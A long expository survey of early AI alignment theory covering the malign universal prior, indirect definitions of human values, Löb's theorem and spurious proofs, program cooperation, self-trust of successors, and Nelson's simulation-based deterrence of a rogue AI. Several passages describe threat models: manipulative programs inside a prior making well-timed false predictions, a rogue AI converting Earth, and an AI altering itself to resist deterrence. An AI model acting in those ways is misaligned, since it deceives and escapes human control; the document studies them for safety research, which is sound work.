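*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) is by a former sceptic who now takes the argument more seriously. The universal prior, like AIXI, does not assume that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. Under the prior, the data might come from inside a star or a random dust cloud, so an honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a thinking being. Simulators who care only about decision makers need almost no extra bits for this. The post still concludes that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice", because the other universe must meet so many conditions. It has to be simple, produce life quickly, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing worlds they can never visit. The simulators also lose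 credibility each time an important moment passes without interference. Dai had answered this last point by suggesting that they could stop a simulation soon after interfering and start another from the unaltered history, so that their total weight never fell.

A commenter on the 2025 post proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time, which keeps the total prediction error below a known limit. Another replied that a limit on total error does not rule out a deliberate, well-timed false prediction. If the limit is 10,000 bits, a program that has been right for years can assign a probability of one in a million to something that then happens and add only about 20 bits of error. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why these limits would rule out programs with goals of their own.

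The sceptics have a reasonable case about ordinary forecasting, because a program that makes false predictions can be checked against later evidence. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room while others use the prior to predict what the person will write. After the year, they feed in the real answer, and any program that got it wrong loses weight. Christiano's 2012 definition has no such correction, because the recording ends before the reflection begins and nobody ever does the reflecting. A program that matches the recording can therefore output any number afterwards. The argument about the prior is uncertain, but even a moderate chance that it is right would make the definition unsafe.

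In 2014 Bostrom suggested an AI that would deliberately give control to distant agents. It would search its model of the world for alien superintelligences and consider what they would output if a message on a screen described the AI's situation and asked for a program to run. As with Christiano's simulated person, no alien would have to see the message. The objection to this proposal is that nobody knows what the aliens would want.

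### Christiano's second definition

In a LessWrong discussion called *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano separated the two parts of his 2012 proposal. The first was to model a person by the simplest program that fits their inputs and outputs. He thought later ideas had mostly replaced this part, and that it had never really been necessary. The second, which he considered more important, was to find out what someone values by working out what they would do in a favourable environment. He also rejected the complaint that a slightly wrong model of a mind would be useless, arguing that an ordinary computer is not hard to predict just because one with a few randomly flipped bits will not do anything good.

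Christiano returned to the second part in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is mainly about getting an AI to reveal what it knows but also includes a new definition of utility. When a reader asked what had been wrong with the old definition, he repeated a concern that the same reader had raised in 2012, that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried, though less, that the simulated people would live in conditions so unlike ours that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

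The new definition uses questions that a power-seeking AI should be able to answer anyway. Each question is about people living in a possible future of the real world, under the AI's protection. The person who exists today chooses a slightly later person to trust with the decision, that person chooses another, and so on. The people at the end of this chain say what they want to happen next, and the AI's utility depends on whether it could bring that about. If it could not, because it failed to gather enough resources or protect people, that future scores badly and the AI looks for another.

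The reader pointed out that the chain might lead to a future the AI considered very unlikely and might therefore predict poorly. Christiano replied that he wanted to rely only on people very similar to those who would really exist. The reader also asked how anyone would get a useful opinion from the last person, who would be busy with their own life. Christiano answered that the AI would ask people only about their own future, as if they were instructing it. They would not know whether it had put them in a good position, so they would have no reason to slant their answers.

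Christiano did not think that this could work completely. Someone in the chain might become wise enough to see that an earlier step had been a mistake, but keep quiet because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future in which they would not exist. The new definition is therefore vulnerable to people with their own interests, much as the 2012 definition was vulnerable to programs. This risk is smaller, since people's interests are at least human, but he said it was not clear how to handle it.

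### Reading values from a brain

In MetaEthical.AI, June Ku tries to remove the human weaknesses from the process. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* summarises her proposal, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult brain. The AI looks for a decision algorithm that has the same structure as a brain's causal processes and compresses the person's behaviour well, and it applies "charity", a preference for interpretations that make the person reasonable. It then works out what the person's thoughts refer to, starting with sense data and moving on to the outside objects that cause them. Finally, it finds the standards that people appeal to when they decide what to value, and follows those standards to their conclusions.

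One questioner preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it assumed less about what ethics is. He also worried that people's moral views depend heavily on competition for status, and that many people may want to keep their views from changing with further thought. Ku answered that her method would ignore such influences and follow only the correct reasoning. She thought they were a bigger problem for Christiano's design, which simulates the whole person, including their biases. The strange conditions of the simulation might also drive that person "subtly insane".

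Ku's criticism of Christiano is fair, but her answer moves the difficulty to defining "correct". Mindermann and Armstrong showed that an observer cannot distinguish a person's goals from their mistakes by behaviour alone. Ku's AI can also see the causal structure of the brain, and charity rules out the explanation in which someone always pursues the opposite of what they want. But the designers have to decide how much charity to use, because with too much, the AI would interpret every habit as a considered choice.

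Another reader doubted that a brain alone contains enough information to show what it wants. A thermostat's switch may control a heater or an air conditioner, and only the wiring outside it shows which temperature it is "trying" to reach. Ku replied that a brain refers to outside things by reasoning about the causes of its sensations, which a thermostat cannot do. The reader agreed but asked who would find this the better explanation, since an AI that could predict every atom in a brain would not need to attribute beliefs or wants to it. Ku's criteria are supposed to make the AI look for wants anyway, so her answer depends on whether they identify the wants that people would recognise.

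Tamsin Leake's "question-answer counterfactual interval", or QACI, which she developed in 2022 and 2023, returns to predicting what a person would do. Someone receives a file of random data, the "question", and some time later, perhaps a day, saves another file, the "answer". The AI's goal refers to what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a real question. An answer can include the question for another imaginary interval, so a chain of short intervals can replace one very long period of reflection. Each simulated person then spends only a normal length of time in an ordinary room, which reduces the risk that Ku saw in Christiano's design. The AI still has to locate the two files in a mathematical description of the world, and Leake's formal version weights the possible descriptions by their simplicity. The influence-seekers in Xu's argument could therefore also be a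 problem for QACI.

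## Agents that choose by proving things about themselves

Even an AI with a perfect utility function has to work out what each of its actions would lead to. This is hard for a program that can read its own code. If the program can predict that it will take one action, taking any other is logically impossible, and it is unclear what "would have happened" if it had. Between 2009 and 2013, several LessWrong writers tried to define good choices for such programs, then moved on to programs that play against each other or build successors. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, undermined their early designs but later made it possible for programs to cooperate.

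### Updateless decision theory

Dai proposed updateless decision theory on 13 August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post does not yet use that name. Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code and must choose an output, given an input containing all its memories and sensory data. Dai treats the universe as a program that calls the AI's code, so the choice determines what every such call returns, as well as the output of any logically equivalent program, such as a predictor's simulation of the AI. The AI works out how the universe would run for each possible output, then picks the output with the highest expected utility.

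In one of Dai's examples, the AI has $100 and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. An AI that pays can expect 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, while one that refuses has $100 either way. After seeing heads, an ordinary agent would drop the tails world from its calculation and refuse, but Dai's AI pays because it keeps both worlds in the calculation.

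This first version chose the output for each input separately. Suppose one copy of the AI receives the input 1, another receives 2, and they win $10 if one outputs A and the other outputs B. Both copies might choose the same letter. In February 2010, Dai repaired this by having the AI choose a single table that gives an output for every input, such as A for 1 and B for 2, which both copies then follow.

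A larger gap in Dai's proposal is how the AI gets the beliefs it needs about what would follow from each output. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies them.

### Searching for proofs

Slepnev replaced the subroutine with a search for proofs. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, posted in August 2010, a program called agent() can read its own code and the code of world(), which calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

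agent() = *a* implies world() = *u*

and takes the action with the highest *u* it has found. Slepnev built on ideas from Dai, Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer.

Slepnev's test case was Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In his program, the prediction is another call to agent(). It is easy to prove from the code of world() that taking only the second box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes only the second.

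The word "implies" creates a danger for these agents because, in logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false. A deterministic program takes only one action, so any statement about what another action would yield is true, however absurd. Slepnev argued that this would not mislead his agent. If the agent proved two different payoffs for one action, it could prove that it would not take that action, and therefore that the action would yield any amount, including more than every alternative. It would then take the action, and its formal system would have proved something false. The argument works only if the agent keeps searching until it finds a proof of that higher payoff.

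A commenter showed that the same problem would arise for an agent that used probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A malicious subroutine gives 99% probability to "action 1 yields 1" and to "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2, which makes both statements true, so scoring the subroutine on accuracy would not expose it. Slepnev agreed that such a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

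### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. It applies to any formal system T that can reason about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. Writing □P for "T proves P", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This limits how far T can establish in advance that its own proofs are sound. For example, if T could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it would also prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

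The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P". T also proves "T proves L", because proofs can be checked within T, and from these two statements it proves P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves P, then P", so T proves "if T proves L, then P". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L and therefore proves P.

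### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give it a program that spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form

(agent takes 5 → payoff is *x*) and (agent takes 10 → payoff is *y*)

where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. The world program pays the agent whatever it takes.

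If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that T proves P and the agent finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
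5. P is therefore true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, which T can analyse, so T proves "if T proves P, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Checking the proof more carefully would not help the agent, because the proof is valid and its conclusion is true. Experience would not correct the agent either, because it never takes the 10.

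A reader objected in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* that the argument uses "the agent proves P" to mean both that a proof exists in T and that the agent's own search finds it. The objection is fair, because Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but does not limit its length, and the agent cannot search forever. Later versions of the theorem for proofs of limited length fill this gap if the search is long enough.

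The LessWrong wiki article *5-and-10* describes a version that is easier to escape. The agent reasons that it will never choose the 5, and that choosing it would therefore bring an enormous payoff, because a false statement implies anything. If T proves only true statements, this cannot happen, because the agent would then take the 5 and make "I will never choose the 5" false. A spurious proof that makes an action look bad avoids this contradiction, because the agent doesn't take the action and the claim that it never will stays true.

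Slepnev credited Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (March 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from another program and follows it only after checking that it is valid. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The other program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that every other action yields at most 5. By the same use of Löb's theorem, this proof exists, so the agent takes action 1. Whoever chooses which valid proofs the agent sees can therefore control what it does.

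### Repairs and their costs

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, posted in December 2011, Slepnev and Nesov had already described a way to block spurious proofs. Their agent first "plays chicken with the universe", meaning that if T proves it will not take some action, the agent immediately takes that action. Otherwise it finds a proven payoff for every action and takes the action with the highest payoff.

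In the five-and-ten problem, T can prove "if the agent takes 10, it gets 10" from the world's code alone. If T also proved "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0", it would prove that the agent does not take 10. The agent would then take 10, making T's conclusion false. So if T proves only true statements, it never proves the spurious payoff. Slepnev first wrote that T would be inconsistent, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that T would only be unsound, meaning that it proves a falsehood.

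The repair needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever finish. The agent uses it to find out whether a proof exists. Without it, the agent could never be sure that a longer search would not find one. The oracle also prevents T from proving what the agent will do by running its code. T could do this for an ordinary agent, and so prove that it would not take the other actions, but T cannot derive the oracle's answers. Nobody can build a halting oracle, however. A limit on proof length makes the search possible without one, but Slepnev objected that such a limit is "a magic constant" that the world's code does not supply.

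The design also gives the agent no answer if some action has no provable payoff. Slepnev was satisfied with it only for "fair" problems, in which such proofs are easy to find. He excluded games between players with different payoffs and the agent-simulates-predictor problem, in which an agent loses by being able to predict its predictor. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* adds that, even with the oracle, the agent may be unable to compare two payoffs if they can be any real numbers. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a 2015 tutorial, restates the design in the logic of □, which makes it easier to analyse but does not turn it into a practical program.

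Another repair is to look for short proofs first. This works in the simplest five-and-ten problem, where the true payoffs follow from a few lines of code. Slepnev's 2012 post shows how it can fail. If the world runs a long calculation before paying out the 10, a proof of the true payoff has to follow that calculation, but the spurious proof does not have to. The proof of the true payoff might grow from 100 lines to a million, for example, while the spurious proof stays at 5,000, so an agent that starts with short proofs finds the spurious one first. If the calculation ends by paying 0 instead of 10, the agent's choice is correct but still based on the spurious proof.

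Readers also suggested adding randomness so that no action is ever impossible. An agent using ordinary probability would then avoid having to divide zero by zero to calculate the expected payoff of an action it is certain not to take. But *Embedded Agency* explains that a little uncertainty does not make the calculated payoff reasonable. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning. If that expectation is why it turns left, its reasoning is faulty.

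A better version, epsilon-exploration, makes the agent take each action now and then. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is close to playing chicken. The drawback is that an action can have different effects when it is unpredictable. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished and teach the applicant that stealing is worthwhile, even though the applicant would lose the job if it stole as a regular policy.

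### The flaw in later theories

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which programs bet on the statements, and it requires that no efficient bettor can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Logical induction is much closer to what Dai's "mathematical intuition" was supposed to supply. But the five-and-ten problem still arises, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows. Suppose the market's prices imply that taking the 10 would yield nothing. The agent takes the 5, all bets about what the 10 would have yielded are void, and nobody earns anything by correcting the mistake. The post calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable". The other obstacle is that nobody knows how to make such an agent updateless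 about the results of computations, in the way that Dai's agent is updateless about a coin toss.

The Troll Bridge problem shows that an agent can reason itself out of a good action even when the alternative is worth nothing. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its theory T is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10. T is consistent, so crossing would be safe. The agent crosses only if T proves that crossing yields 10.

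1. Suppose that T proves that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must have found a proof that crossing yields 10. T therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross.
3. T can also run the agent's code and confirm that it does cross. T is therefore inconsistent, and the troll destroys the bridge.
4. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10".
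5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays put.

Playing chicken does not help here. An agent that plays chicken would cross if T proved that it would not, but then T would be inconsistent and the troll would destroy the bridge.

A closely related example also refutes the idea that the shorter of two proofs gives the action's real payoff. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the agent searches for proofs up to a fixed length and takes action 1 if it finds a proof that action 1 yields 10. There is a short proof that action 1 yields 0, and its length grows only as the logarithm of the search limit. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than the limit, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one.

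Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, has the same difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory* and traces it to the view that behaviour is rational if it serves the agent well. The theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision computes. To compare outputs, the agent has to ask what would be true if the function gave a result that it does not give, which is like asking what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. People can answer this in worked examples because they look at the problem from outside and have already decided which part of the world is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant list how the agent itself could answer it as an open problem.

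Researchers who study the five-and-ten problem think it matters because it shows that nobody can say precisely how an agent inside the world should evaluate its options. They do not expect capable machines to choose a $5 bill over a $10 bill. The language models of 2026 do not choose actions by searching for proofs about their own code, so the problem is not evidence about how they behave.

### Programs that cooperate

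The same theorem led to one of the period's clearest successes. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. The question is whether two programs that can read each other's code can do better.

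An agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if a single variable in its opponent's code has been renamed. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, bases cooperation on proofs instead. The project began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, and Dai, Slepnev, Nesov, Dewey, Armstrong and Hibbard commented on drafts and partial results.

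A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect them to wait for each other for ever or to defect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short derivation. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If T proves P, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. This follows from FairBot's code, so T can prove "if T proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, T then proves P, and both programs cooperate. If T proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so an opponent cannot exploit it.

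This is the same argument as in the five-and-ten problem, but with a better outcome. In both cases the program takes one action if it finds a proof and another by default, and by Löb's theorem, a proof exists. The designer's choice of default decides whether the result is good. For example, a reversed FairBot defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it prove by the same steps that they will defect, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

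| Program | Against its own copy | Against a program that always defects | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Reversed FairBot | Both defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Both cooperate | Both defect | PrudentBot defects |

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues also described PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Unlike FairBot, it therefore does not cooperate with programs that would cooperate with anyone.

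A commenter on the halting-oracle post had pointed out in 2011 that this kind of cooperation works only because the design favours one outcome in advance. Choosing that outcome is easy when both players prefer the same one to mutual defection, but the design doesn't specify how to choose when there are several ways to cooperate and each player prefers a different one.

FairBot's unlimited search was another weakness. Andrew Critch removed it in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), which proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. Two programs that search only for proofs of up to *k* symbols will cooperate if *k* is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the cooperation result for DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", under a weaker assumption.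 Critch had assumed that T can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first's. The 2026 paper allows the second proof's length to grow as any fixed power of the first's, and proves that this bound holds.

No one yet knows how large *k* must be. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a list of problems for mathematicians, includes the problem of finding an explicit threshold above which two FairBots cooperate in some specific formal system. It suggests starting with two simple programs and a weak system, and searching by computer for the smallest *k* at which they cooperate. Until someone does this, the theorem shows that bounded programs can cooperate, but not that any real program could run the proof search in practice.

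### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself has to decide whether its next version is safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a paper that Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong in 2013 as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building an agent much like itself, so that the pattern repeats. Workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 helped refine the results.

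Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves the agent's goal. The agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but finds proofs much faster.

1. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve the goal.
2. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take an action *b* only if T proves "*b* achieves the goal".
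3. To conclude that *b* really achieves the goal, it needs "if T proves that *b* achieves the goal, then *b* achieves the goal".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves "*b* achieves the goal".
5. The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that every action the successor might take achieves the goal.

Doing so would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can work out things the agent has not. The same obstacle affects an agent that stays as it is and relies on its own future decisions, as people do all the time. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone driving to a new city plans the route in advance but leaves each step to their future self.

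A natural repair is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can trust a successor that uses T₂, which can trust one that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any successor that relies on its own proofs. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only makes the chain longer. Each generation also reasons with fewer assumptions than the last, although self-improvement was meant to make it more capable.

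A design that lets every agent in an endless chain fully trust the next one risks the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button at some point, and it can press the button now or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself. It reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and that whatever tomorrow's version proves is true. It concludes that leaving the button alone today achieves the goal. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. None of them contradicts itself, but they have all proved something false. The descending chain avoids this because the agent that uses T₀ has no successor to rely on and must press the button itself.

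A successful theory has to avoid both failures. In 2019 *Embedded Agency* reported that existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same obstacle affects standard logics of knowledge and belief, as well as agents that search for proofs in arithmetic, once those logics allow sentences that refer to themselves. One common logic of belief has a rule that an agent never believes a contradiction, and the agent believes every rule of the logic, including this one. By Löb's theorem, an agent that believes "I do not believe any contradiction" does believe one, so the logic is inconsistent. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics of this kind. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the problem while keeping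 a plausible account of knowledge and belief.

Another way around the obstacle is to stop requiring proof. An agent that thinks its successor's conclusions are 99% likely to be right can approve the successor without step 3. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. This is progress, because most of the early proposals assumed agents that maximise expected utility. The results leave open how an agent with limited computing power could reach 99% confidence in a successor that can think of things the agent cannot.

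Developers in 2026 decide whether to release a new model by testing it, so they do not face the obstacle in its original form, but it still matters to people who want a guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's result as a reason to give up on fully certifying a successor, and proposes only approximate trust over a limited period. A fixed deadline also prevents an agent from putting off a task forever, but it does not guarantee anything about what the successor does after the deadline.

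## Plans that depend on committing first

FairBot can cooperate with its copy because both programs want the same outcome. When two sides want different outcomes, each may gain by committing to its behaviour first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash, but if both do it at once, they crash. Several plans from before 2015 relied on the author's side committing first, but nothing in the formal set-up determined which side would do so.

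### Nelson's promise

In 2007 Nelson posted a plan on SL4 for deterring an AI that people had no power over. He supposed that in 2040 people would build either a friendly AI or, by accident, a rogue one that wanted to calculate a number to 400 decimal places and would turn Earth into computing hardware to do it. Under his plan, people would promise in advance that if they got the friendly AI, they would have it run a copy of the rogue AI they might have built, with the same goal, beliefs and observations. They would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared people, but switch it off before it finished if it tried to destroy humanity. A real rogue AI that had read this promise on the internet could not rule out that it was the copy.

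The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2004 that a rational human villain should give in to a similar threat, as Nelson (2007) noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence*. Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion.

An earlier draft on Nelson's blog works out the incentive for a limited version of AIXI. The AI gets 1 if it takes over without regard for people, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable freedom. If it gives probability *p* to being the copy, ignoring people has an expected value of 1 − *p*, so it leaves them that freedom when *p* is above 0.001. Under the universal prior, this holds as long as the program describing the copy's situation is no more than about 10 bits longer than the one describing the real AI's, since 2^10 is 1,024.

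The argument has five premises. Nelson's December 2007 list and a revised 2012 list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, describe ways each premise could fail.

1. *People may get a friendly AI, and would then keep the promise.* Once safe, they might lose interest, or keep the promise in some cheap way that had no effect.
2. *The friendly AI can run a convincing copy.* This might take too many resources, break later ethical rules about creating minds, or let the copy escape.
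3. *The rogue AI takes seriously the idea that it is the copy.* It might destroy the world before considering the idea, or its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world is real.
4. *The reward is worth more to the AI than what it gives up.* This fails if the AI cares only about things outside any simulation, or if it wants as much of the universe as possible and even a small concession is expensive.
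5. *The AI responds to the incentive.* It might have a policy of ignoring coercion, or of retaliating against it.

Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of success but was worth trying given the stakes. He also admitted that neither he nor his readers would ever change their behaviour because of such an argument.

LessWrong readers added that people could not simulate every possible rogue AI. One answer was that a random sample would do, provided that each AI thought it had a reasonable chance of being included. The objector replied that an AI might want to calculate any of a great many numbers, so the chance of sampling an AI with a particular goal would be low. *Message to Any Future AI*, a later paper, tries to make the argument directly to AIs. It tells any AI reading it that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence, and it discusses "Rolf Nelson's attack" as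 part of the case.

### Who moves first

In 2010 a LessWrong reader disputed that people have the first move in Nelson's plan, even though they make the promise decades before the rogue AI exists. The reader argued that the rogue AI could alter itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it did not understand such threats. When the friendly AI later ran the copy, the copy would do the same, so punishing it would achieve nothing. The rogue AI would therefore have become "the first mover in your simulation".

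Another reader replied that people could resolve to punish the copy whether or not it had altered itself. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to alter itself. The table gives the AI's expected reward under each combination of policies, using Nelson's figure of 0.999 and an invented 10% chance that the AI is the copy when people run copies.

| People's policy | AI ignores the threat | AI gives in |
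|---|---|---|
| Run and punish copies regardless | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Run copies only of AIs that would give in | 1 | 0.999 |

If people have already committed to the first policy, the AI does better to give in. If the AI has already made itself ignore threats, people would waste resources by running copies of it, so they do better with the second policy, and the AI gets 1. The objection and the reply are both valid, but they make different assumptions about who committed first. Dates do not settle which assumption is right, because each side is responding to a prediction of the other.

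Other commenters on SL4 reworked the plan as a trade. A rogue AI that wins in one possible world spares the people there, and in return a friendly AI that wins in another finishes the rogue AI's calculation. The trade doesn't require either AI to doubt whether it is in a simulation. But the rogue AI has to care about calculations in worlds it will never see, and each AI has to trust the other to do its part. A LessWrong reader added that doing this for every possible rogue AI might use up the resources of a future that had gone well.

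The trade removes the threat but doesn't settle how much the friendly AI gives in return. If the rogue AI loses 0.001 by sparing people, and the friendly AI would give up to 0.1 for it, both benefit from any amount in between. Each side would like to commit to the amount that suits it best before the other does.

### When better prediction loses

Gary Drescher, who has written on decision theory, described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. This is now called the agent-simulates-predictor problem. The payoffs are the usual ones:

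| Prediction | Agent takes only the second box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

The agent can run the predictor's program and see what it predicts. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, whatever the prediction is. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can foresee this reasoning in general terms, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that could not check the prediction might have got $1,000,000.

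*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* proves this for a formal model by Slepnev. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but considers only proofs up to a fixed length. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, which is weaker, but can search proofs of any length. It looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on in descending order, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

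1. The predictor's search is finite, so the agent can prove what the predictor will do.
2. If the predictor expects the agent to take one box, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, the agent finds no proof of a payoff above $1,000, and again takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor expects the agent to take both and leaves the second box empty.

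The agent succeeds if the two swap methods, so that the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length and the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent cannot run through an endless search, but ZFC proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about the agent is true. The agent can therefore show that the predictor will be right about it, and hence that taking one box pays $1,000,000. It has no proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box.

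In the first model, the agent cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so a commenter thought taking both boxes might be reasonable for it. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box pays $0 and never proves that it pays $1,000,000.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a simpler game, also by Slepnev. A person and an updateless agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, so they write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

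The prediction does not have to be perfect. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* shrinks the game so that the players share $3 and each asks for $1 or $2. A player who asks for $2 gets it whenever the other player foresees this and settles for $1. Against a predictor that is right 60% of the time, asking for $2 therefore pays $1.20 on average, while asking for $1 always pays $1. A commenter compared the person to a rock resting on a car's accelerator, which would win any game of Chicken. Another reader asked why the predictor could not make itself an agent that always writes 9. It could, and a person who knew this would write 1, but a person who had already decided on 9 would still write 9, and both would get nothing.

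### Blackmail that depends on the victim's policy

An updateless agent does well when the problem is defined so that the other side responds to the agent's policy. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a wealthy trading AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher can predict the AI's response from its source code, and releases the virus only if the AI will pay. An AI that considers only the effects of its actions will pay once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. An updateless agent has a policy of refusing, so the researcher never releases the virus.

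Letting the first AI rewrite itself would not always help. If the researcher already has its original code, the AI treats the researcher's prediction as something it can no longer affect. Committing to refuse would then seem to cost it an extra $50 million if the blackmail came, so it does not commit. If it were sure that the version of itself in the researcher's prediction would not commit either, it would pay $49 million to avoid being made to commit.

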